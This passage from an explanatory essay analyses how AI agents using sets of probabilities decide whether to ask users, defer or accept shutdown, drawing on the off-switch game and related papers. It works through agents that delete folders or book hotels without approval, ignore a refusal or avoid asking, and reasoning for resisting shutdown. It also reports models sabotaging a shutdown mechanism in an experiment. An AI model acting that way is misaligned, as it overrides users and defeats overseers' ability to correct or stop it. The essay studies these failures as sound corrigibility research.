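| Exactly 1 | Act | Do nothing | 1.5 |

In the second row, either reply still widens the range of probabilities for A, but this is harmless because acting remains best throughout the new range. In the third row, the agent knows that "yes" is more likely to mean A than D, yet it would still give up as much as 0.3 to avoid the reply. If the range extends up to 1, asking is at least as good as not asking once the lower end reaches 0.75. An informative reply therefore removes the problem only if the agent is confident beforehand that the reply will be informative.

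A person who received a puzzling "yes" would probably ask what it meant, but the maximin agent in the first row would not if a second question carried any penalty. Its probability for A now runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the user certainly meant D, and the agent would incur the penalty and then do nothing. With a penalty of 0.1, asking therefore has a lowest expected value of −0.1 even if the answer would be perfectly clear, which is worse than giving up at once. A precise agent that still gave A a probability of 1/2 would accept a penalty of up to 0.5 for the same answer.

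So a very wide credal set can discourage asking even when the reply will be clear. It's therefore better to get a clear reply the first time, for example by offering the user two buttons marked "Delete" and "Archive". If the probability of A is known to be 1/2, the maximin agent would give up as much as 0.5 for such a reply, just as a precise agent would.

### Losing half of a hedge

The loss comes from the preference for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow. Acting after "yes" is a good bet if m is high, and acting after "no" is a good bet if m is low. An agent that acts without asking in effect holds both bets, so its uncertainty about m cancels out. Once it hears the reply, it holds only one of them, which a maximin agent does not want by itself.

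This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that whether it is better to act after "yes" should not depend on what the agent would have done after "no". If the agent would have acted after "no", acting after "yes" raises the plan's lowest expected value from −0.5 to 1. But if it would have done nothing after "no", acting after "yes" lowers that value from 0 to −0.5. Ye credits Peter Wakker with identifying this dependence as a key reason why theories without independence give agents a motive to avoid evidence.

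Bradley and Steele describe how to construct such a case for any rule that ranks all acts but reverses some preferences that independence requires. An agent that follows a softer rule than maximin can still refuse to ask. In Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model, if the agent thinks that m is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has an ambiguity aversion of α = 0.25, it acts after either reply, so asking does no harm. With α = 1, it does nothing after either reply and would accept a loss of up to 1 to avoid asking. The change occurs at an α of about 0.61.

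*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 paper by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, gives a similar example. All three have developed decision theory for sets of probabilities, but others think that such cases count against the whole approach. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who explained the Ellsberg choices as a habit of suspicion, argue that ambiguity aversion has such unreasonable consequences over time that we should doubt the theories that allow it. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied that these consequences are trade-offs to be expected of anyone who is not neutral towards unknown probabilities. His reply has some force here, because the coded answer does replace a known chance with an unknown one. But it implies that an agent may reasonably give something up to stay ignorant, and a designer who wanted ambiguity aversion so that the agent would ask more questions has little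 reason to accept that.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks sets of probabilities with an example in which nobody learns anything. There are two bets on some statement H:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lose 10 | Win 15 |
| Second | Win 15 | Lose 10 |

Someone offers the agent the first bet and then immediately the second. The agent knows that both are coming, and its opinion about H doesn't change in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both is worse whatever happens. A precise agent never refuses both, because the first bet is attractive if its probability for H is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4.

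Now suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The lowest expected value is −5 for the first bet and −7.5 for the second, so a maximin agent that considers each bet separately refuses both. Maximality and E-admissibility also permit an agent to refuse each bet, because refusing has the highest expected value under some of its distributions.

The bets correspond to two subtasks of an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to "book a room for Monday's meeting" and then boards a plane. The user has one meeting in the morning and another in the afternoon. A room is worth 15 if the user needs it and −10 if not. Booking a room for the morning is the first bet, with H as "the user meant the afternoon", and booking one for the afternoon is the second. Booking both guarantees 5, but an agent that handles the bookings one at a time may make neither.

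Elga considers several ways to rule out the double refusal and rejects them all. One is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. Elga replies that someone who thinks the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability should also doubt that it supports exact betting odds. Another is for the agent's interval to narrow to 0.6 to 0.8 after it refuses the first bet, so that it will accept the second. (Williams's proposal for keeping an agent consistent about which files are "old" works similarly.) Elga objects that refusing a bet teaches the agent nothing about H, so it shouldn't change the interval, just as putting on a rain poncho shouldn't make someone more confident that it will rain.

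The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept the second bet if it refuses the first. Elga replies that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered the first, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. Elga makes the same objection to a rule that allows each refusal but forbids refusing both. Elga concludes from these failures that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

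This seems too strong as a conclusion about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele respond that the argument, if it worked, would also show that people can never reasonably leave any goods unranked. As Elga notes, Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, because it need not use the same distribution for both decisions. Levi may be right about rationality, but the user still has no room.

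Another simple remedy in the booking case is to choose among whole combinations of subtasks. Booking both rooms has a lowest expected value of 5, compared with 0 for booking neither, −5 for the morning alone and −7.5 for the afternoon alone, so maximin selects both. Maximality and E-admissibility also rule out booking neither, because booking both is better under every distribution. Elga's objection to judging sequences concerns the rationality of each separate choice, and a designer who cares about the total result can tolerate that problem. However, the agent must know all its subtasks at the start, and in a long job it often does not.

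### Planning ahead and its price

A maximin agent can also avoid the double refusal by predicting its own later choices. If it accepts the first bet, it will accept the second, because this turns a possible loss into a certain gain of 5. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second and end with 0, so it accepts the first. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed this out, and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argued that Elga had not ruled out every decision rule for sets of probabilities. Elga's correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), agreed that maximin escapes the original argument, but added that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

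Predicting later choices in this way is called sophisticated choice. Bradley and Steele compare it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast because he knows he will otherwise jump overboard when he hears the sirens. This foresight keeps the maximin agent from refusing both bets, but it also makes the agent refuse the coded reply.

The agent refuses even though the reply would do no harm according to any distribution in its set, if that distribution alone guided all the later choices. An agent certain that "yes" means A would expect 1.5 from asking, and so would an agent certain that "yes" means D. Bradley and Steele explain the refusal by treating the set as a committee. Each member knows that the others will have a say after the reply arrives and that the committee will then do nothing, so every member agrees that it is better not to ask.

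The underlying problem is dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent will later not want to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand. Before the coded reply, the agent assigns a value of exactly 1 to the plan of acting whatever the user says. After either reply, it would rather do nothing. The table compares three ways of handling this, assuming that the agent loses a small amount of value by avoiding the reply.

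| Kind of agent | What it does | Lowest expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Asks, expecting to act, and then does nothing | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to avoid the reply and acts | 1 minus the payment |
| Resolute | Asks and acts whatever the reply | 1 |

A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it. Ye shows that such an agent always has reason to prefer more free evidence to less. Someone who decides whether to take an umbrella without checking the forecast has two plans, taking it or leaving it. Someone who will check the forecast has four: take it regardless, leave it regardless, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is dry. More evidence never removes a plan, so the best plan cannot become worse. The argument does not assume the independence axiom, so it also covers maximin.

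The drawback is that a resolute agent must sometimes do what it no longer prefers. Elga finds it mysterious why an agent that does not mind breaking plans should count a plan as a reason to act. This may trouble designers less, because they can program an agent to follow a plan whether or not the plan gives it a reason to act. But they may still object to the plan itself, which has the agent ask its question, get the answer "no" and carry out the act anyway. The agent's calculation supports this because the agent has no idea what "no" means, but few users would be happy with an agent that behaved this way.

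### Rules that permit asking

Bradley and Steele prefer to drop the requirement that an agent rank all its acts. Under maximality, the agent may either act or do nothing after each coded reply, so it can't predict what it will do. If "yes" means A, asking could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on which permitted acts the agent chooses. Paying a small amount δ to avoid the reply and then acting is worth 1 − δ, which lies within that range. Bradley and Steele count one option as worse than another under a distribution only if its best possible value is below the other's worst. Neither option here is worse, so the agent may ask or refuse.

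They then prove that maximality, extended in this way, never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. For any distribution in the set, the act with the highest expected utility after each answer is among the permitted acts. The possible values of asking under that distribution therefore include the value of always choosing that act, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not asking. Hence not asking cannot beat asking under any distribution in the set. E-admissibility gives the same guarantee.

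But the agent may still accept a loss to avoid evidence, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets can exclude this altogether. They conclude that a rational theory may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but may not require it. That is a sensible standard for judging theories but a weak guarantee for a deployed agent, which would need a further instruction to ask whenever asking is permitted. Even with that instruction, the agent might do nothing after every coded reply and get 0, when it could have expected 1 by acting without asking.

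### Trusting one's better-informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes another way to value evidence that does not depend on how an agent plans a sequence of choices. An agent values evidence if it defers to the opinions it would have after learning more. Deferring here means treating someone as an expert, not letting a human decide. An agent finds a bet desirable if the bet has a positive expected value under every distribution in the agent's set. On Molinari's stronger principle, if the present agent learns that its better-informed self would find a bet desirable, it should find the bet desirable too. Molinari proves that an imprecise agent that conditionalizes always defers to its informed self in this way. If the bet has a positive expected value after each of several answers, its average over those answers must also be positive.

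This is compatible with dilation. After a coded reply, the informed agent finds neither acting nor refusing to act desirable, so the present agent has no opinion to adopt. White objected that an agent that knows its probability will spread to the whole range from 0 to 1 should already have that range. In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) answers that the agent should match its entire future credal set, not just the interval for one statement. If it learns that it is about to have the credal set that follows "yes", it should adopt that set now. An agent that is certain to conditionalize always satisfies this requirement, even in White's puzzle.

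In the first paper, Molinari also suggests a way to make asking harmless. Suppose the agent has two options and picks one as a default before it asks. After the reply, it switches only if every distribution in its set favours switching. Molinari proves that, under every distribution, following this rule is better than taking the default without asking, provided that some answer would lead to a switch. When the reply is coded and acting is the default, the agent never switches, and asking is worth 1. If the chance that "yes" means A is between 0.9 and 1, the agent switches to stopping after "no", and asking is worth at least 1.3.

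The rule protects the agent only relative to its default, which might be a bad one. If the chance that "yes" means A is between 0.6 and 1, a "no" probably means the user did not want the act. The agent still carries it out, because not every distribution favours stopping. If the act is deleting a folder, a designer would want the opposite default, so that the agent leaves the folder alone unless every distribution favours deleting it.

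Molinari acknowledges other limits. The result covers only choices between two options, so it does not directly apply to an agent that can delete a folder, archive it or leave it alone. Supporters of maximin may also reject this definition of a desirable bet. An agent that trusts its informed self in Molinari's sense may still be permitted to pay to avoid becoming informed.

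## Whether an ambiguity-averse agent defers to a human

An agent that defers leaves the final choice to the human, unlike one that asks a clarifying question. This avoids some of the problems with coded replies, because an agent with no choice left to make cannot abandon a plan it preferred beforehand. But its results depend on how well the human decides.

### The off-switch game

The standard model of this choice is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an assistance game about a single act. The act is worth U to the human, but the agent does not know U. The agent can act at once, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling an off switch. The model applies equally well to an agent that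 asks permission to delete a folder.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the game with an assistant that could book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant treats U, the booking's value to the user, as equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the booking instead, there is a 60% chance that the user wants the hotel and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise the user refuses and the result is 0, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding an average loss of 20 in the other 40% of cases.

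Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for any single distribution over U, deferring is never worse than the best alternative if the human approves the act exactly when it is good for them. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare the result to Good's theorem about free information.

If the human makes no errors, deferring yields the larger of U and 0, which is at least as good as acting (U) or switching off (0). Deferring therefore has at least as high an expected value as either alternative under every distribution in a credal set, and so at least as high a lower expectation. A precise agent and a maximin agent can both defer, so this argument for deference doesn't require imprecise probabilities.

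Imprecision can do some harm if proposals take up the user's time. Suppose the agent's credal set includes a distribution under which the user certainly dislikes the hotel. In that worst case the user refuses, so deferring is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. If the time taken by a proposal lowers its value by 1, the worst case becomes −1 and the maximin agent does nothing, while the precise agent in Russell's example still expects 17 from proposing.

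### When the human can make mistakes

Neth points out that the agent may not learn what the user really wants. A noisy line could turn "yes" into "no", and people sometimes lie about their preferences or deceive themselves. In Neth's version of the hotel example, U is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average if the user wants it and −5 if not, which makes booking without asking worth 40. If the user's verdict is wrong with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

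0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

With no errors, deferring is better by only half a point. Once e is above about 1.2%, a precise agent books the hotel without asking.

The agent is still trying to help the user. If e is 2% and the user refuses, there is a 15.5% chance that the user wanted the hotel after all. The possible gain is nine times the possible loss, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and the agent expects to do better by ignoring the refusal.

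The threshold is so low partly because a bad hotel does little harm. Suppose instead that deleting a folder is worth 10 if the user wants it gone and −100 if not, and that keeping it is worth 0. The agent is 95% sure the user wants it gone. Deleting without approval is then worth 4.5, while proposing the deletion is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so a precise agent waits for approval unless the user errs more than about 34% of the time.

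Neth's human is also as likely to err about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly err when little is at stake. In their model, the human approves with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, and a larger β means more noise. If this human replaces Neth's, the agent keeps deferring until the human errs in about 8% of cases, because most of those errors concern hotels worth almost nothing either way. Some people still err too much to be trusted with the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

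Which mistakes the human makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the act is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. With Neth's payoffs, wrongly refusing a good hotel loses 45 on average and wrongly approving a bad one loses 5. A user who approves everything never refuses a good hotel, so deferring to that user is worth 40, the same as booking without asking. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a supervisor who approves every proposal unread, even though deferring to one provides no protection.

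Neth concludes that human error brings back a problem the off-switch game was meant to avoid. Designers hoped that an unsure agent would let people correct it, so that nobody would have to specify human goals exactly. But for any human error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident agent acts alone. In the hotel example, if the human errs one time in a thousand, the agent acts alone once it is more than about 99.1% sure. Whether the agent defers therefore depends on its prior, which may be as hard to get right as the goals. A credal set might help, since the agent would not rely on a single prior.

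### When the odds are unknown

The variants below extend Neth's hotel example to an agent with a credal set, a case Neth does not work out. They keep the average payoffs at 45 and −5 and give each option's expected value over the whole credal set. Two probabilities in the example could be unknown: the chance q that the user wants the hotel, and the error rate e. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the off-switch game to two probabilities, that the human prefers the act and that the human is rational.

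| Credal set | Book alone | Defer | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q from 0.7 to 0.95, e = 0.02 | 30 to 42.5 | 30.84 to 41.89 | Defer |
| q = 0.9, e from 0 to 0.3 | 40 | 28.2 to 40.5 | Book alone |
| q from 0.7 to 0.95, e from 0 to 0.3 | 30 to 42.5 | 21.6 to 42.75 | Book alone |

When only the user's wishes are uncertain, aversion to unknown probabilities makes an agent more inclined to defer, as its supporters hope. A precise agent with q = 0.9 books alone, because booking is worth 40 and deferring 39.68. The maximin agent defers because q might be only 0.7. Maximality permits both acts, since booking alone is better whenever q is above about 0.845.

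When the human's reliability is uncertain, ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect. A precise agent with e = 0.01 defers, because deferring is worth 40.09. The maximin agent books alone, because deferring could be worth as little as 28.2. Only booking alone now has known odds, so an agent that prefers known odds bypasses the user. Maximality again permits either choice.

The same thing can happen with a more dangerous act. Suppose the error rate in the example of the folder the user probably wants gone could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The lowest expected value of proposing the deletion is 3.7, compared with 4.5 for deleting without approval, so the maximin agent deletes the folder. A precise agent that put the error rate at 20% would propose the deletion and wait, because the expected value of doing so would be 6.6.

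In these examples, the maximin agent behaves like a precise agent that uses the lowest q and the highest e in its set. The table shows how unreliable the user can be before the agent books the hotel on its own.

| Lowest chance that the user wants the hotel | The agent defers if the highest error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 20.6% |

Aversion to unknown probabilities therefore favours deference only when the agent knows less about the user's wishes than about the user's reliability as a judge. This may well be the case with a supervisor who has reviewed hundreds of proposals, because the agent can learn from that record how reliable the supervisor is even if a new instruction is unclear, but with a new user the agent knows little about either.

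A designer could have the agent assume that people's verdicts are always right. Neth doubts that this would work, because many tasks require an accurate model of human psychology, and an agent that ruled out misleading signals would do badly at them. A milder option is to measure how often supervisors err and give the agent a fixed error rate. But this only prevents the agent from assuming the worst about its supervisor. If the rate is 5%, the agent with q between 0.7 and 0.95 still books alone.

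### Listening and deferring

Another of Neth's arguments applies to imprecise agents even if the human never errs. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid information, and an agent with no incentive to learn what the user wants might have no incentive to defer.

But unlike an agent that defers, an agent that only listens can still overrule the user. In Neth's example with an error rate of 2%, the precise agent books the hotel whatever the user says, so listening is worth exactly 40, while deferring is worth slightly less. Listening never makes this agent worse off, but Neth calls it "cold comfort" that an agent will hear people out and then ignore them.

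Neth notes that the two arguments therefore apply to different versions of the game. If the human's verdict takes effect automatically, the agent may refuse to defer because the verdict could be misleading. If the agent decides after hearing the verdict, it may refuse because it is averse to information. So information aversion gives no reason to avoid a human who makes no errors and whose verdict takes effect automatically. Deferring to that human is a single act that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the user wants, so a maximin agent can choose it even if it would avoid information elsewhere.

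Information aversion does matter when the human is unreliable. Suppose the maximin agent, with q = 0.9 and an error rate between 0 and 30%, may overrule the user. If the user refuses, the expected value of booking ranges from −5, if users never err, to about 34.7, if they err 30% of the time. The agent decides by the minimum, −5, and does not book. If the user approves, it books. Because it obeys the user either way, listening is worth 28.2 beforehand, the same as deferring. The agent can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 11.8 to book before the user could comment.

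A precise agent that put the error rate at 15% would willingly listen to the user, then book the hotel whatever the user said. The maximin agent would respect a refusal but has a strong reason to avoid receiving one. Which agent is safer depends on who decides when to consult the user. If the surrounding software shows the user every proposal before anything happens, aversion to unknown probabilities makes the agent more obedient. If the agent decides, the same aversion can lead it not to ask.

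### When the agent knows something the human does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent may be right to act alone even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files and has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent has obtained code that works on only one of the versions. The user knows only which version is installed, and the agent knows only which version the code is for. All four combinations of installed version and code version are equally likely.

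| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| User has version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent waits only when it has the newer code and runs the older code immediately, since the older code does little harm on the wrong system.

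Replacing the even odds with a credal set does not make the agent defer. If v is the chance that the user has version 2.0, always waiting is worth 2v and the better policy is worth (3 + v)/2, which is higher unless v is 1. A maximin agent that knew nothing about v would therefore also run the older code without approval.

The obvious solution is for the agent to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But they also found cases in which limited communication, or a better-informed human, made the agent defer less. An agent asking permission to delete a folder should therefore describe what it found inside, because if it only asks for a yes or no, the user may be a worse judge than the agent.

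### Learning preferences from choices

In the hotel example, the agent starts with beliefs about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the agent acquires them. The human first sends the agent a list of choices between pairs of options. For example, a cook might report preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The agent uses the list to estimate how much the cook values every possible recipe. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one, or propose the new one and let the cook decide.

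Random noise affects each of the cook's comparisons, so the cook often misjudges two recipes of similar quality but rarely prefers a terrible one to a good one. Benavoli and colleagues proved the following results.

| Human's choices | Agent's beliefs about the human's utility | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Certain | At least as good as the alternatives |
| No errors | Uncertain | Always best |
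| Some errors | Certain | Never best |
| Some errors | Uncertain | Best if its expected value is high enough |

Uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible human but does not guarantee it, which agrees with Neth's example. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that when errors follow a fixed rule, the human gains nothing by sending a dishonest message, because the agent tries to maximize the human's payoff. This answers part of Neth's worry about strategic signals, though random errors complicate the result.

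They then add a penalty for messages. Deferring requires one more exchange with the human, so an agent without uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no errors. An uncertain agent defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. They conclude that people who value an off switch should not penalise communication with the agent.

In another version, which is closer to the question of imprecision, the human cannot distinguish two options whose values differ by less than some limit. Deferring then has a set of possible payoffs instead of one, and a small penalty for the human's indecision lowers them all. Benavoli and colleagues consider two decision rules. Under the cautious rule, an uncertain agent defers only if the lowest expected payoff in the set is at least as high as the best alternative's. Under the permissive rule, it is enough for the highest expected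 payoff in the set to match or exceed the best alternative's. Caution again makes the agent less willing to defer, because the imprecision is in the human's decision.

Benavoli and colleagues presented this work at a symposium on imprecise probabilities, but they model the agent's beliefs with a Gaussian process, which is a single, precise probability distribution over possible utility functions. The theorems compare agents with such a distribution to agents that are certain, so they do not show whether a credal set would lead to more deference.

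The same is true of their simulations. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences from it, and an agent estimated the function using one of four methods. One method kept only the most probable function, which they treat as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network with no measure of uncertainty. An agent using this method never deferred. The other methods kept a distribution, exact or approximate, and led to broadly similar decisions. The theorem predicts that an agent with no uncertainty will never defer to a fallible human, so the runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it. They support giving an agent some representation of uncertainty, and a single distribution was enough for that.

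In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that designers can themselves make people seem error-prone. Companies often train language models on data from people who had to choose the better of two answers, even when they could not compare them. Someone who cannot compare the answers may choose differently the next time, and the agent will take this for irrationality. Such data could weaken the agent's deference, since it has less reason to defer to people it considers unreliable.

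The follow-up also describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. Doubt about what people wanted does not easily explain the sabotage, because the models had been instructed to allow shutdown. Representing ambiguity in instructions better would probably not have prevented it.

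### Whether deference fades as the agent learns

If deference depends on uncertainty, an agent that keeps learning may eventually stop deferring. In the off-switch game, the advantage of deferring shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of U, and then even a small human error rate or a small penalty for asking is enough to make it act alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a stronger form of this worry, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised against the approach of Russell's research centre. An agent that expects to find out what people want by watching them might prefer to stay switched on, finish learning and then act on what it learned. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off even while still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the human's decision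 is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that this does no harm if the agent learns correctly, because it will then resist only when switching it off would be a mistake. But an agent whose starting beliefs leave out what people actually want is dangerous, because more evidence can make it confident of something false. A credal set offers some protection if at least one of its distributions gives the truth appreciable probability, though the whole set can leave out the truth just as a single prior can.

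A designer could also make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect in a version of the game where the agent gets a noisy hint about the human's preference. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more acts to choose from.

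An imprecise agent still faces this trade-off, even though its uncertainty is not artificial. Suppose the agent in the hotel example knows that the user's verdicts are wrong 2% of the time and has records of similar hotels, all of which the user stayed at and liked. A precise agent with a flat prior stops deferring after five such records, when its probability that the user wants the next hotel reaches 6/7. A maximin agent that uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 stops after eleven, when its lower probability reaches 11/13. The credal set delays the change by six hotels.

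This assumes that the records are perfectly accurate. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) showed in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that if every record has some chance of being wrong, however small, and the agent takes this into account, its interval for the next case stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many records it sees. This is a form of belief inertia, and it affects the same Dirichlet model that learns quickly from perfect records. Very rare errors would hardly affect a precise agent's estimates.

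A maximin agent can choose to do nothing rather than defer to the user, which is not what a designer would want. If the agent's lower probability that the user wants the hotel is 0, booking has a lowest expected value of −5. Deferring has a lowest expected value of −0.1, because the user might approve a bad hotel by mistake, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore does nothing, and because its uncertainty never fades, it still proposes nothing after a thousand successful stays.

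According to Piatti and colleagues, the agent cannot learn because its credal set includes distributions that put almost all their probability on one outcome. Removing those distributions would let it learn, but its deference would then fade as its lower probability rose. A credal set that stays wide whatever the evidence therefore keeps the agent uncertain only by preventing it from learning, and even that may not preserve its deference.

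It may be enough for the agent to stay cautious about things it has never seen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that weights many models of the world by the evidence. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It can also let a mentor choose an action, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might achieve much more. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero, so ordinary deference fades even though the agent plans for the worst case.

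However, they also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event. For any event that its models can describe, one of the models matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward from then on. No evidence from before the event can rule this model out, so the agent will still consider it if the models it keeps cover a large enough share of its belief. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, and the agent either does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. For example, if nobody had ever emptied a shared drive, the agent would probably not do so on its own.

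The guarantee holds only if the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and the models it keeps may have to account for very nearly 100% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent would require too much computation except with very simple models. The protection also covers only actions without precedent, so once the mentor has emptied one shared drive, the theorem no longer rules out the agent emptying others. The agent starts with a single prior, which determines the weights of the models and therefore which ones it keeps. Its caution comes from planning for the worst of those models, so a designer could get this caution without giving up precise probabilities.

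## When the user has no settled preference

The off-switch game assumes that an act has a definite value for the user, even if the agent does not know it. But a user who wants both a tidy disk and a complete record may never have decided which matters more. If so, the user has incomplete preferences, so the agent could not learn whether to delete or archive the folder, however much evidence it gathered about the user.

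People also fail to choose for simpler reasons. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions unclear options, lack of time and the effort of working out the answer. An agent can often help by describing the options more clearly or by waiting.

### The test of small improvements

A user who cannot choose between two options might find them equally good, or might have no settled preference between them. One can tell which by slightly improving one option. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, despite preferring mint with chips to plain mint. If they found pistachio and mint equally good, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

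The same can happen with the folder. The payoffs below are the same as in the original example, but the columns now represent two things one user cares about, rather than two things the user might have meant.

| Act | Value for tidiness | Value for a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | -100 |
| Archive | 4 | 10 |
| Archive with an index | 5 | 11 |

The index improves archiving in both respects, but deleting is still tidier, so the user may remain undecided. A user who had been indifferent between the two would now choose the indexed archive.

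The test can mislead if the user can't notice differences below some limit, as in one model from Benavoli and colleagues, because a small bonus may then go unnoticed. But a bonus of more than twice that limit would always produce a preference. With the two values in the table, by contrast, no gain in tidiness would rank deleting above archiving, because deleting would still destroy the record.

### Sets of utilities and sets of probabilities

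The usual model of incomplete preferences is a set of utility functions, with one option preferred to another only if it has higher utility under every function in the set. Maximality compares options the same way across a set of probabilities, and the arithmetic can be identical too. If tidiness has weight w and the record has weight 1 − w, archiving is worth 10 − 6w and deleting is worth 110w − 100, which are the formulas from the original example with w in place of p. An agent that allows every weight from 0 to 1 therefore chooses between the two acts just as it would with a credal set from 0 to 1. Maximality permits both, and maximin selects archiving.

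The two models differ once the agent can ask the user. If the user is undecided and states no preference, the agent has lost 1 by asking and still has to choose. Asking and then archiving is worth 3 for tidiness and 9 for the record, each 1 less than archiving straight away.

One utility function with a set of probabilities ranks any two outcomes that are sure to happen, so it cannot represent an ice cream customer who knows exactly what each flavour is like and still has no settled preference. Conversely, a set of utility functions with a single probability distribution cannot explain the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, because every function that favours winning ranks the bets by their probability of winning.

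Maximin is harder to justify with a set of utilities, because it compares numbers that may have no common scale. Suppose the first option is worth 3 for tidiness and 6 for the record, and the second is worth 5 and 4. Maximin picks the second, because its lower value is 4 and the first option's is 3. Doubling all the tidiness values doesn't change how the options rank on tidiness, but the first option is now worth 6 and 6 and the second 10 and 4, so maximin picks the first. This problem does not arise with a set of probabilities, because every distribution applies to the same payoffs.

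Lederman (2023) raises a further difficulty in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. A consumer can trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, but has no preference between either trade and keeping their current fruit. A coin toss between the trades yields one extra apple and one extra orange on average. If the consumer values each fruit in proportion to its quantity, every utility function in the set favours the coin toss over keeping the current fruit. Yet the toss always results in one of the two trades, and the consumer prefers neither to what they already have.

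Lederman proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this. It allows someone to prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that the axiom conflicts with independence and other plausible axioms when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and develops a consistent theory that gives up independence.

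A similar coin toss between two bets with unknown odds is less puzzling. If each bet might win 4 or lose 2, at least one possible outcome is better than not betting, whereas the undecided consumer has no such outcome.

### Deferring to an undecided user

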